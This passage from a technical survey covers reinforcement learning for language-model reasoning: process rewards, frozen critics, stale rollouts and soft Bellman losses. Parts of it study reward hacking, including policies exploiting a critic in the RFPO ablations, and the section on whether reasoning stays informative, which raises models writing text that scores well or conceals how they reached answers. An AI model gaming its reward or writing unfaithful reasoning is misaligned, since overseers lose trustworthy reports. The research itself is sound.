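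The baseline adds another complication because training subtracts $\bar r^{\,-i}$ at every remaining token. The total subtracted therefore depends on how much the policy writes afterward, but a true baseline cannot depend on what comes later. If the other solutions' rewards average −0.001 per token, 1,000 extra tokens with zero reward raise the advantage by 1, as much as a correct answer does. If they average +0.001, the same tokens lower it by 1.

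Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PRIME and, for comparison, with outcome rewards alone. The model initially averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming tests. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone, and PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps. PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer steps to match the outcome-only run's training reward, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it reached that reward about twice as fast. With 16 solutions per problem instead of four, PRIME still led by about 4.4 points.

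Updating the scorer during training was essential. A scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen was accurate at first but became less so as the policy changed. Scorers that kept training on the policy's latest solutions improved. The best policy came from a scorer with no advance training.

Cui and colleagues also tried the scorer's running total as a baseline, which did much worse than using the same scores as rewards. They concluded that process rewards work better than value models, but the comparison is not a fair test of baselines. The running total is on the scale of log-odds, while the outcome is 0 or 1. For a solution with a 5% chance of success, an accurate total would be about −3, which turns an outcome of 0 into an advantage of +3. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but it can be noisier than with no baseline. Applying the sigmoid to the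 total first would have put both on the same scale.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the separate objection that PRIME's scorer learns only from the sum of its token rewards. Scores of +2 and 0 for two steps fit a correct answer exactly as well as 0 and +2, so the training data barely determines which step gets the credit. The TPPO critic from the previous section also adds up changes in log-odds, but its training compares the running total with the outcome at every prefix.

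Gao and colleagues make a similar correction. They divide the running total by the number of tokens so far and train this average at every prefix. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the score on ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in written solutions, rose from 25.4 to 39.1. A policy trained with the new scorer averaged 16.3%, versus 14.0% with a scorer trained on pairs of better and worse solutions. The policy is still rewarded for changes in the running total, not in the average that the scorer was trained on, so the rewards are still not changes in the probability of success.

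### Progress under a different policy

Setlur and colleagues reward progress, but they measure it with a second policy, the prover $\mu$. If $V^\mu(s)$ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly from prefix $s$, the progress made by a step is

$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t).$$

A network called a process advantage verifier is trained on sampled continuations to predict this. The policy gradient then weights each step by $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \alpha A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$, where $Q^\pi$ is the usual credit for the outcome and $\alpha$ scales the bonus.

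Using the policy as its own prover does not help. Outcome rewards already provide $A^\pi$ on average, so adding $\alpha A^\pi$ only multiplies the gradient by $1+\alpha$.

Crediting each step with only its own progress also matters. If later progress counted too, the progress terms would sum to $R - V^\mu(s_t)$, and the prover's value would serve only as a baseline. The method therefore depends on giving up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. It steers the policy towards steps from which the prover would succeed, even if the policy itself would not.

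A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step. Either way its success rate hardly changes and the bonus is close to zero. Provers that take the best of $K$ attempts by the policy show this clearly, since

$$Q^\mu = 1-(1-Q^\pi)^K.$$

The table applies the formula to two pairs of alternative steps. Each entry is the prover's success rate after the better step minus its success rate after the worse one.

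| Prover | Hard problem: policy succeeds 10% or 2% of the time | Easier problem: 60% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (the policy itself) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Best of 32 | 0.49 | practically 0 |

The right prover strength therefore depends on the problem. When Setlur and colleagues used verifiers to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search for solutions, best-of-4 provers worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

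The prover also has to agree reasonably well with the policy about which steps are good. For small updates with exact values, Setlur and colleagues derive a lower bound on the policy's improvement that is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

averaged over prefixes. The first term is large when the prover distinguishes between the steps the policy might take. The second is negative when the prover prefers steps that are bad for the policy. Neither requires the prover to be the better mathematician.

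In the reinforcement learning experiments, the best prover for both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter policies was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The policies soon overtook it, but its fixed verifier continued to help. Their final accuracy was more than 7% above that of policies trained on outcomes alone, and they reached the outcome-only level in one-sixth to one-fifth as many training iterations. Building the verifier takes additional sampling because its labels come from continuations at many prefixes. With the verifier guiding the search, the trained policies also solved some problems within 16 or 32 attempts that the original model had failed to solve in 256.

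The last result fits the argument for rewarding progress, since the bonus can reinforce good steps even in failed solutions.

### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek's developers tried process reward models and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
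3. A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates the process.

The developers found process rewards useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale training. They also avoided learned rewards for the final answers to reasoning problems, so their third objection is not specific to process rewards. They add that their failure does not show the approach cannot work.

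PRIME answers the first objection by scoring tokens, the second by learning only from outcomes, and the third by continually updating the scorer. The updates make hacking harder, but the second answer is incomplete because a scorer can learn to predict outcomes without learning which steps cause them. Zhang classes critics, process reward models and model judges as proxies unless researchers calibrate them against sampled continuations or interventions.

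PURE takes another approach and changes how step scores are combined. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adding up imperfect scores lets a policy exploit any step that scores too high by mistake. PURE instead assigns the solution's lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and gives later steps no credit. Ten steps scored at 0.9 are then worth no more than five. But since an extra step can lower the minimum and never raise it, this rule may discourage a policy from writing out its reasoning.

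Cheng, Li and colleagues, who developed PURE, report average scores of 53.3 with process and outcome rewards together, 49.3 with process rewards alone and 48.3 with outcome rewards alone. However, the five scores they list for process rewards alone average 48.3, the same as for outcome rewards, rather than 49.3. Nearly all of the combined method's lead comes from one test, on which it scored 82.5 and the other two methods each scored 60.0. On the remaining four tests, it leads by about 0.6 points on average. Process rewards therefore roughly matched outcome rewards here, which is notable because DeepSeek had found process rewards unworkable, but the evidence that the two work better together is weak.

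### A frozen critic as the only reward

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) went further and removed the answer checker from the last stage of training. Its method, reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), freezes a critic trained in an ordinary PPO run and uses it as both the reward and the baseline. The name "reward-free" is slightly misleading, because the critic had already learned from 563,200 checked solutions.

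The reward for a response $y$ of length $\ell$ is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(y) - b(\ell) > \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v(y)$ is the critic's value at the last token, $b(\ell)$ corrects for length, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The researchers fitted the correction and the threshold once, on 512 checked responses, where the resulting reward agreed with the checker 93.4% of the time. The advantage at each token is $\hat r$ minus the critic's value there.

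The critic underrates long responses, so its scores need a length correction. Long responses are wrong more often, but length and score had a correlation of −0.43 even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. The correction compares only responses with the same outcome, so it removes this bias without removing the score difference due to correctness.

Li and colleagues tested what happens without these safeguards:

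- **Raw critic score.** Responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score climbed to 0.70 above the true accuracy, while accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points.
- **Threshold without length correction.** Responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps, and accuracy fell by about 4 points.
- **Length correction without a threshold.** Accuracy on the 2026 AIME peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with an answer checker, then fell to 16.2%. The policy had started at 21.2%. Responses grew by a third, until almost all of them hit the length limit.

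With both safeguards, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps. The threshold works because once a response passes it, a higher score earns no more reward. It does not stop the reward from drifting, and by step 300 the share of responses the critic approved was 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Using the real checker for a random half of the responses reduced this gap to 1.3 points.

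After 300 steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the critic averaged 41.1% over four tests, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the checker. Li and colleagues describe this as parity, but the shared starting policy already scored 40.0%. The critic added only 1.1 points and the checker 1.8, which left little room for a difference between the methods. On the training problems, policies trained with the critic improved about half as much as those trained with the checker.

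RFPO's clearest benefit is speed. Without critic updates, a run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. The run that produced the critic took 939, so it would take about nine later runs to save that much compute, although the same run also produced the starting policy. The critic can also score unfinished responses. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the training responses were incomplete, yet RFPO averaged 47.6% on test problems, compared with 46.6% for PPO. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no responses finished, and only 21% of those the critic rated above the threshold were correct. Training with this limit lowered test accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%.

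RFPO seems best suited to extending a successful run on similar problems. The frozen critic cannot correct its own mistakes, so occasional checks are sensible where a checker is available.

### Whether the reasoning stays informative

People read a model's written reasoning partly to find out how it reached its answer. Rewarding that text could make it less useful for this, because the policy might learn to write reasoning that scores well while reaching its answers some other way.

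The nearest evidence comes from the RFPO run that peaked at 29.2%. At the start of training, a response stated its own answer 1.8 times on average. By step 250 the average was 68, and 91% of responses never closed their reasoning section. Common warning signs did not reveal the change: exact repetition stayed at about 1%, the policy's randomness barely changed, and the critic's average score stayed close to the true success rate. The model produced much of this text because it scored well, and the text gave a reader no more information about how the model had solved the problem. "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" is a milder case of this.

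DeepSeek's developers based their helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but their safety reward covered the reasoning as well. They also rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance, so a reward can improve how the reasoning reads without improving the reasoning itself.

None of these experiments measured whether the text still reflected how the model reached its answers. Researchers could test this by training matched policies with and without step rewards, planting a hint in some problems, and comparing how often the written reasoning reveals that the model used the hint. Step rewards have been shown to distort the text, but the further risk that they lead models to conceal their reasoning is plausible and untested.

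A value used only as a baseline does not carry the same risk. Suppose a model writes "I have checked this" without checking anything, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 before falling back. At $\lambda = 1$, those words get an advantage of $R - 0.5$, which the brief rise does not affect. At $\lambda = 0$, they get +0.3 and the text after them gets −0.3, so training reinforces the false claim.

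Lower settings of $\lambda$ thus bring back part of the problem, even though the total over the rollout still depends on the true outcome. Continuing to train the critic gives some protection, because a phrase that does not predict success eventually stops raising its estimate, though this can happen too late. In the PPO runs that collapsed on long reasoning, the critic's estimates were never added to the reward, but at $\lambda = 0.95$ their bias still made the policy cut its reasoning short.

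## Training on rollouts from older versions of the model

A rollout becomes stale when the policy changes after generating it. One cause is splitting a large batch of rollouts into several updates, because the policy has already changed by the second update. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the same total number of rollouts and updates, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 28.5% when each update used newly collected rollouts, and 26.8% when the system collected four times as many at once and split them into four updates.

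Asynchronous training is a larger source of staleness. Some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the policy, so training never stops to wait for a long rollout. The policy lag is the number of updates between generating a rollout and training on it. Some systems also load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so several versions of the model write parts of the same solution. Bai and colleagues train this way and discard rollouts with a lag of more than 16 updates.

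Even when the weights are identical, generation and training can give the same token slightly different probabilities, because they usually run on different software that rounds differently. Recomputing a token's old probability in the training software may therefore not give the probability used during generation. Hu and colleagues store the original probability with each token, as do Hou and colleagues in SAO, their method for asynchronous training.

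### Why exact correction fails

The exact correction weights a stale rollout by the product of its tokens' importance ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token rollout is 1% more likely under the current policy, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If every token is 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004.

In practice the ratios vary in both directions, since their average under the old policy is 1, but the variance of their product still grows exponentially with length. If each ratio is independently 1% above or below 1, the variance of the product after $n$ tokens is $1.0001^n - 1$. This is about 0.1 at 1,000 tokens and about 9 at 23,000. At a variance of 9, 1,000 weighted rollouts are about as informative as 100 rollouts from the current model. If each ratio is instead 10% above or below 1, the variance is about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens.

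Most methods therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for the probability of choosing that token after the stored prefix, but Bai and colleagues show that two errors remain. The old policy generated the prefix, which the current policy might rarely reach, and it generated the continuation that determined the reward. In the counting problem, suppose the old policy succeeded 60% of the time after the correct first step and the current policy succeeds 90% of the time. The stored rewards still reflect the 60% success rate, and the ratio at the first step doesn't correct for that.

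Hu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimated expected reward. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of next tokens at position $t$. If no advantage exceeds $A_{\max}$ in size, the error is at most

$$2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big)^2.$$

With $A_{\max} = 1$ and a difference of 0.0001 at every token, the bound is 0.02 for 1,000 tokens but 2 for 10,000. An estimate of an expected reward between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for long solutions.

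### Clipping, masking and rejecting

PPO's clipping doesn't limit the gradient when a token with negative advantage has become much more likely. If the token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.20, its gradient is multiplied by 20. Such cases are rare on fresh data but more common on stale data.

SAO removes these tokens from the update. In its mathematics experiments, it keeps a token only if its ratio is between 0.7 and 6, regardless of the sign of its advantage. The upper limit affects only tokens that were unlikely when they were sampled, because a probability above one-sixth cannot rise sixfold. The lower limit introduces a bias. If a useful token's probability has fallen by half, PPO would still raise it, but SAO leaves the token out. Even so, this mask made training much more stable. Hou and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps of asynchronous training,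 while GRPO with the mask did not.

FlashREINFORCE instead accepts or rejects whole rollouts. For a token whose probability was $p$ at generation and is now $q$, it computes

$$d = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and rejects the rollout if the average of $d$ over its tokens exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.001 and 0.01 in the experiments. This measure reflects how much probability has moved, which a ratio does not. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and a fall from 0.003 to 0.002 have the same ratio, but $d$ is 0.23 for the first and 0.0002 for the second.

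The rule biases training towards rollouts that the current policy would still write in much the same way. It can also miss changes in the policy, because probability can move among tokens that the old policy did not choose. In one run, a threshold of 0.003 rejected 0.13% of rollouts. The rule's benefit appeared late in training. Over seven evaluations after update 5,000, a model trained with the rule averaged 32.1% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 30.2% for a model trained without it.

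Hu and colleagues also applied the same threshold, 0.001, to single tokens instead of whole rollouts. Training then collapsed by update 1,237, whereas the whole-rollout version was still stable at update 2,160. They attribute the collapse to masked tokens staying in the prefix of every later token. But tokens also stay in the prefix when nothing is masked, and their unmasked run on another model did not collapse. The threshold is also much stricter for a single token than for a rollout's average. It removes a token whose probability has moved from 0.30 to just over 0.32, which SAO's mask would keep. The experiment is therefore evidence only against very tight token masks.

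### The critic's own staleness

At each stored prefix, the critic is trained to predict the reward that the old continuation earned. The critic therefore learns the success rate of the older policies that generated its data, which is lower than the current policy's if the policy has been improving. Correcting the target would require multiplying the importance ratios of all the remaining tokens, which would cause the same explosion in variance.

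The damage from the critic's errors depends on $\lambda$. If the critic predicts 0.6 where the current policy would succeed 90% of the time, fresh rollouts get an average advantage of +0.3 at $\lambda = 1$. This offset adds noise but no bias, as with any baseline. Bai and colleagues show that the same holds on stale data if each token is weighted by its importance ratio. Below $\lambda = 1$, the critic's errors at later prefixes also bias the update. An accurate critic would remove that bias, but not the bias from stale prefixes and continuations, so fresh data still matters.

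### SAO: one rollout per problem

GRPO makes staleness worse because it cannot compute an advantage until every rollout in the group is finished. Suppose seven of eight rollouts take ten minutes and the last takes 40. If the system updates the policy every five minutes, it makes six updates while the first seven rollouts wait. Bai and colleagues found that GRPO had the largest policy lag of the methods they tested, and that the lag dropped sharply when a run switched from groups to single rollouts.

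SAO, published in July 2026, generates one rollout for each of 128 problems instead of eight for each of 16, so each rollout can be used for training as soon as it finishes. Without a group mean, SAO needs a critic to provide the baseline, and SAO's gains depend on the critic's accuracy. The double updates and frozen attention layers described above help keep it accurate. Hou and colleagues also pretrain the critic on much more data than usual. They call this essential, but their ablations do not vary the amount of data.

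The last change applies when the model can call a tool such as Python. The tool's output becomes part of the prefix, but the model did not generate those tokens. SAO leaves them out of the advantage calculation and links the value at the end of one piece of model-written text directly to the value at the start of the next. If a call returns an error and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the drop counts towards the advantage of the last token of the call. The value after the output still depends on what the tool returned, so Hou and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe it as filtering out the randomness of the tool's response. However, the critic no longer has to produce meaningful changes in value at every token of the output.

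Using a single value for each turn worked less well than using one for each token. After 400 steps, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was at most 87.3% with turn-level values and 89.8% with token-level ones.

The table compares SAO with GRPO using the same mask, both on 30-billion-parameter models. The models could use Python on the mathematics tests. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues.

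| Test | GRPO with mask | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The gains on mathematics were consistent and appeared mainly after about 400 steps. The gain on software was 14 issues. SAO differs from the GRPO run in both its critic and its use of single rollouts, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

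### Doing without the pretrained critic

Because SAO's pretrained critic is not public, Bai and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't need one. Their Li²SAO, from October 2026, is the method mentioned earlier that starts with groups of rollouts, here eight per group, and later switches to single rollouts. In the group phase, the critic's target leaves out the group mean, so predicting how hard a problem is doesn't help the critic match its target. The critic also skips the part of each rollout that is identical to one with the opposite outcome, and an extra loss pushes its final values for correct solutions above those for wrong ones. In the main experiments, the switch came at steps 142 and 137, just before the latest permitted step, 150.

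The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. Accuracy in the table is averaged over three years of AIME problems. GRPO's times are for the faster of two ways of splitting the GPUs between generation and training.

| Method | Text only: accuracy | Hours | With Python: accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 36.4 | 61.8 | 39.6 |
| SAO without pretraining | 61.9 | 31.8 | 63.2 | 35.5 |
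| Li²SAO | 67.0 | 28.9 | 64.6 | 33.1 |

The group phase mostly fixed the slow start. At step 100 on text-only problems, Li²SAO scored 42.5%, compared with 25.2% for SAO without pretraining. Its lead over GRPO was 10.4 points at step 200, 1.4 at step 300 and 3.4 at step 500, so the final margin is uncertain. But the method clearly saves time, even though it also trains a critic. Groups require less computation at the beginning, when responses are still short.

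On SWE-Bench Verified, Li²SAO raised one 30-billion-parameter model from 21.6% to 27.2%, compared with 24.6% for GRPO and 25.4% for SAO without pretraining. On a model already specialised for programming, Li²SAO scored 54.2%, GRPO 52.8% and SAO without pretraining 53.2%. These results show that a critic can be useful without separate pretraining, but Li²SAO has not been compared directly with the original SAO, so it is not known whether it performs as well.

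### FlashREINFORCE: single rollouts without a critic

FlashREINFORCE, from November 2026, still uses a single rollout per problem, but its baseline is the mean reward across all the problems in the batch. Each batch is used for one update. The method also uses token ratios, the rule for rejecting rollouts and a loss that gives every rollout the same total weight.

Subtracting a batch mean gives noisier advantages than subtracting a group mean because the batch mean ignores differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 90% and the other half 10%. The variance of the advantages is 0.25 with the batch mean and 0.09 with each problem's true success rate. However, using a batch mean allows the same number of rollouts to cover more problems.

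Weighting rollouts equally prevents long failures from dominating the update. Suppose half the rollouts succeed, successes have an advantage of +0.5 and average 1,000 tokens, and failures have an advantage of −0.5 and average 3,000. If every token has equal weight, negative advantages outweigh positive ones three to one. When Hu and colleagues switched to equal token weights partway through a run, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates. With equal rollout weights it was 17.2%. GRPO's division by length removes this imbalance, which matters more here than the bias towards long wrong answers for which the division has been criticised.

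*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps equal token weights and fixes the imbalance by subtracting a mean in which longer rollouts count for more. In the example, this mean is 0.25, so successes get +0.75 and failures −0.25, and the totals over all tokens cancel. In a short test on simulated household tasks, this raised a combined measure of learning by 10.7 percentage points compared with averaging over rollouts.

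SPO++ also stores a success rate for each problem, which is a compromise between a batch mean and a critic. A past result's weight in that rate falls by 12.5% with each new version of the policy. A result's age depends on when the policy generated it, not on when it reached the trainer. The stored rate works best when problems recur often. If 1,500 problems come up evenly at 128 per update, about 12 updates pass between attempts at the same problem. If each update produces a new version, a result loses about four-fifths of its weight by the next attempt.

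Hu and colleagues tested FlashREINFORCE for longer than most methods are tested. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and its average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. A 30-billion-parameter model with access to Python remained stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight. After 800 updates, it averaged 67.1% on three tests, compared with 60.3% for GRPO at a lag of one. GRPO also used a different loss, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of using single rollouts.

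A more careful comparison kept the loss, data and lag the same and changed only the baseline and the grouping. One version used 128 problems with one rollout each, and the other used 32 problems with four rollouts each. Over 30 evaluations, the single-rollout version scored 0.43 points higher on average, but the grouped version scored 0.22 points higher over the last seven. Scores typically differed by 0.8 points between consecutive checkpoints, so the two versions were practically equal.

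### Whether the critic is worth adding

No experiment compares SAO with FlashREINFORCE directly. SAO scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME and FlashREINFORCE scored 60.8%, both with similar 30-billion-parameter models. But SAO started from a version trained for long reasoning and could use up to 128,000 tokens, while FlashREINFORCE's model had thinking disabled and a limit of 18,432 tokens.

Hou and colleagues tested single rollouts without a critic, using the mean of each problem's eight most recent rewards as the baseline. This scored only 79.8% on the 2025 AIME. But it is a poor proxy for FlashREINFORCE, because those eight rewards may come from much older policies, while the batch mean that FlashREINFORCE uses is always recent.

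FlashREINFORCE's controlled comparison suggests that using single rollouts does not by itself improve accuracy. If that also holds for larger models and longer text, most of SAO's four-point lead over masked GRPO probably comes from the critic. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a critic helps most when a rollout contains several distinct decisions, as it does when the model uses Python. Without pretraining, SAO scored below GRPO on text-only problems but above it with Python. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that a critic could assign credit better across the turns of a long task.

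FlashREINFORCE is therefore the better starting point for short, single-turn problems, and for anyone who lacks the memory or experience to train a critic. SAO is better supported for long tasks with tools, although its evidence comes from runs that used a pretrained critic. S3AC's single-rollout comparison, discussed later with other tests against outcome-only training, is also relevant to this choice.

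### Replaying useful groups

Replay reuses old rollouts deliberately, whereas in asynchronous training stale data is a side effect of saving time. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces POPO, which replaces groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails with recent groups that had mixed results. This fills the batch, as DAPO's dynamic sampling does, but without generating more text. The replay buffer holds only enough groups for one batch, and POPO uses the newest first.

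PPO's clipping can stop a replayed token from contributing to training. For example, a token might have had a probability of 0.30 under the old policy that generated it and 0.40 after further training. If its advantage is positive and PPO clips relative to the old policy with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limit is 0.36, so the token contributes no gradient. POPO instead clips relative to the policy at the start of the current update, which raises the limit to 0.48, and multiplies the loss by 0.40/0.30 to correct for sampling the token from the old policy. In an ablation, clipping relative to the old policy slowed learning, and omitting the correction made training collapse. Drawing groups at random from a buffer ten times as large also made training collapse.

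On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, POPO scored 60.4%, compared with 61.5% for DAPO and 51.6% for GRPO. POPO and GRPO each used 205,000 rollouts, while DAPO used 877,000. With a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, POPO reached 63.3% accuracy in 34 hours, compared with 63.2% in 55 hours for DAPO.

POPO doesn't help with problems that the policy has never solved. *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second buffer for hard problems and retries them every few updates. Problems that have become solvable re-enter training with new rollouts instead of the old ones. The rest of the batch can include mixed groups from the last three steps.

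BAPO averaged 56.0% on five mathematics tests with 733,000 rollouts, while GRPO reached 51.6% with 677,000 and DAPO reached 54.2% with 1.9 million. After three passes over the data, BAPO had made progress on 31% of the problems that the model initially failed in all eight attempts, compared with 19% for GRPO.

BAPO's ablations are harder to reconcile with POPO's results. On Countdown, BAPO scored 60.3% with retries but only 47.8% without them, below GRPO's 49.4%. Replaying old groups alone therefore hurt performance here, while it accounted for most of the gain in POPO. The two papers used different models, BAPO's batches were often only partly full, and BAPO corrects relative to the policy that generated the text, which slowed POPO. Any of these could explain the difference, so replay needs testing in the setup where it will be used.

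### Updates without importance ratios

Some methods train on stale rollouts without any importance ratios, which should make them badly biased. One explanation for their success is that they are implicitly pessimistic about moving away from the stored data. Let $W$ be the probability of a whole rollout under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy $\mu$. Since $W \ge 1 + \log W$, for rewards that are never negative

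$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[WR] \ge \mathbb{E}_\mu[R(1+\log W)].$$

The left side is the current policy's true expected reward, provided that the old policy could have generated every rollout the current one can. The gradient of the right side is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,\nabla\log\pi]$, which is the plain REINFORCE update on old rollouts with no ratios. Training without ratios therefore maximises a lower bound on the true objective. If a successful rollout becomes twice as likely, its weight in the bound is 1.69 instead of 2. If it becomes ten times less likely, its weight is −1.30 instead of 0.1. Maximising the bound strongly discourages the policy from abandoning solutions that worked, even when it has found better ones.

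The argument fails once a baseline gives failed rollouts negative advantages. The inequality then reverses for those rollouts, and the policy can keep raising the objective without limit by making them less likely. This is one reason to keep ratios, masks or some other restraint on negative updates. Training only on successes avoids the problem but can lose too much information. When Hu and colleagues removed the failures from a tool-use run that still used ratios, accuracy was 9.8% instead of 36.2% and the model stopped calling the tool. Other losses need no ratios because their optimality condition holds on any text, whichever policy wrote it.

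## Learning from stored solutions with the soft Bellman equation

When training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, the best policy satisfies an equation that holds for every solution. A loss that measures the error in this equation on each solution separately needs no importance ratios.

### The best policy under a penalty

The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own rollouts. For a problem $x$ and complete rollouts $y$, training then maximises

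$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

To find the maximum, define

$$V^*(x) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big], \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R(y)-V^*(x))/\beta}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ add up to one. Solving the second definition for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives $J(\pi) = V^*(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $V^*$, the optimal value, is the highest score any policy can reach. Taking logarithms gives the condition that the methods below rely on:

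$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = R(y) - V^*(x).$$

Suppose the reference policy writes eight rollouts for a problem, two of them are correct, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A correct rollout contributes $e^2 \approx 7.39$ to the average and a wrong one contributes 1. The average is $(2\times 7.39 + 6)/8 = 2.60$, so the optimal value is $0.5\log 2.60 = 0.477$, compared with a mean reward of 0.25. If these eight rollouts are representative, the best policy makes each correct one 2.8 times as likely and each wrong one 0.385 times as likely, which raises the probability of success from 0.25 to about 0.71. The optimal value is lower than 0.71 because it subtracts the penalty, which is 0.234 here.

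In general, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy has no chance of solving a problem, the best policy has no chance either.

### From one prefix to the next

The same argument works from any prefix $s$, with $V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]$. For each token it gives

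$$V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = \beta\big[\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big],$$

where the value of a finished rollout is again its reward. This is the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy sets the value of a state to the value of its best successor, while the soft version uses a weighted average of exponentials, which approaches the maximum as $\beta$ approaches zero. Adding the equation up over a rollout cancels the intermediate values and returns the whole-rollout condition.

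The table applies it to the failed rollout from the counting problem, with $\beta = 0.5$ and the original policy as the reference. The last column is the factor by which the best policy multiplies each step's probability.

| Step | Success rate afterwards | Optimal value afterwards | Change in optimal value | Change in the step's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.717 | | |
| 1. Counts both lists correctly | 0.6 | 0.788 | +0.071 | × 1.15 |
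| 2. Ignores the overlap | 0.1 | 0.247 | −0.541 | × 0.34 |
| 3. Adds 33 and 20 | 0.1 | 0.247 | 0 | × 1 |
| 4. Answers 53 | 0 | 0 | −0.247 | × 0.61 |

The best policy therefore makes the false claim about a third as often, takes the correct first step slightly more often, and performs the valid addition just as often as before.

### What the stored data must cover

A loss can penalise the squared difference between the two sides of the whole-rollout condition. With the correct $V^*$, the best policy $\pi^*$ has zero loss on every rollout, whichever policy generated it, so $\pi^*$ still minimises the loss when the rollouts come from an old policy. Calculating the loss requires the probabilities that the current and reference policies assign to the stored text, which can be computed for any text.

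Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* why the KL penalty is essential. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring rollouts, and we know only that the others' reward is no higher than the maximum, so there is no equation to fit. They also prove that, for updates that weight whole rollouts and subtract one baseline per problem, only two designs can leave the best policy unchanged. One multiplies all the importance ratios in a rollout, which causes the explosion in variance described in the previous section. The other uses the KL penalty and a baseline that equals $V^*$ once the policy is optimal.

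Stored data still has to cover the relevant solutions. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that any data that includes every possible rollout identifies the same best policy, if the model can represent it. Real buffers contain only a tiny fraction of the possible rollouts. If the buffer for a problem holds one wrong approach, the loss makes that approach less likely but may shift its probability to another wrong approach that isn't in the buffer.

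To guarantee a good result, Cao and colleagues therefore need the data to cover every policy that training could produce. They weaken this requirement by lowering the baseline by a constant, which has the same effect as adding some plain imitation of the stored rollouts. With extra assumptions about the set of policies, they can then guarantee that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data covers well.

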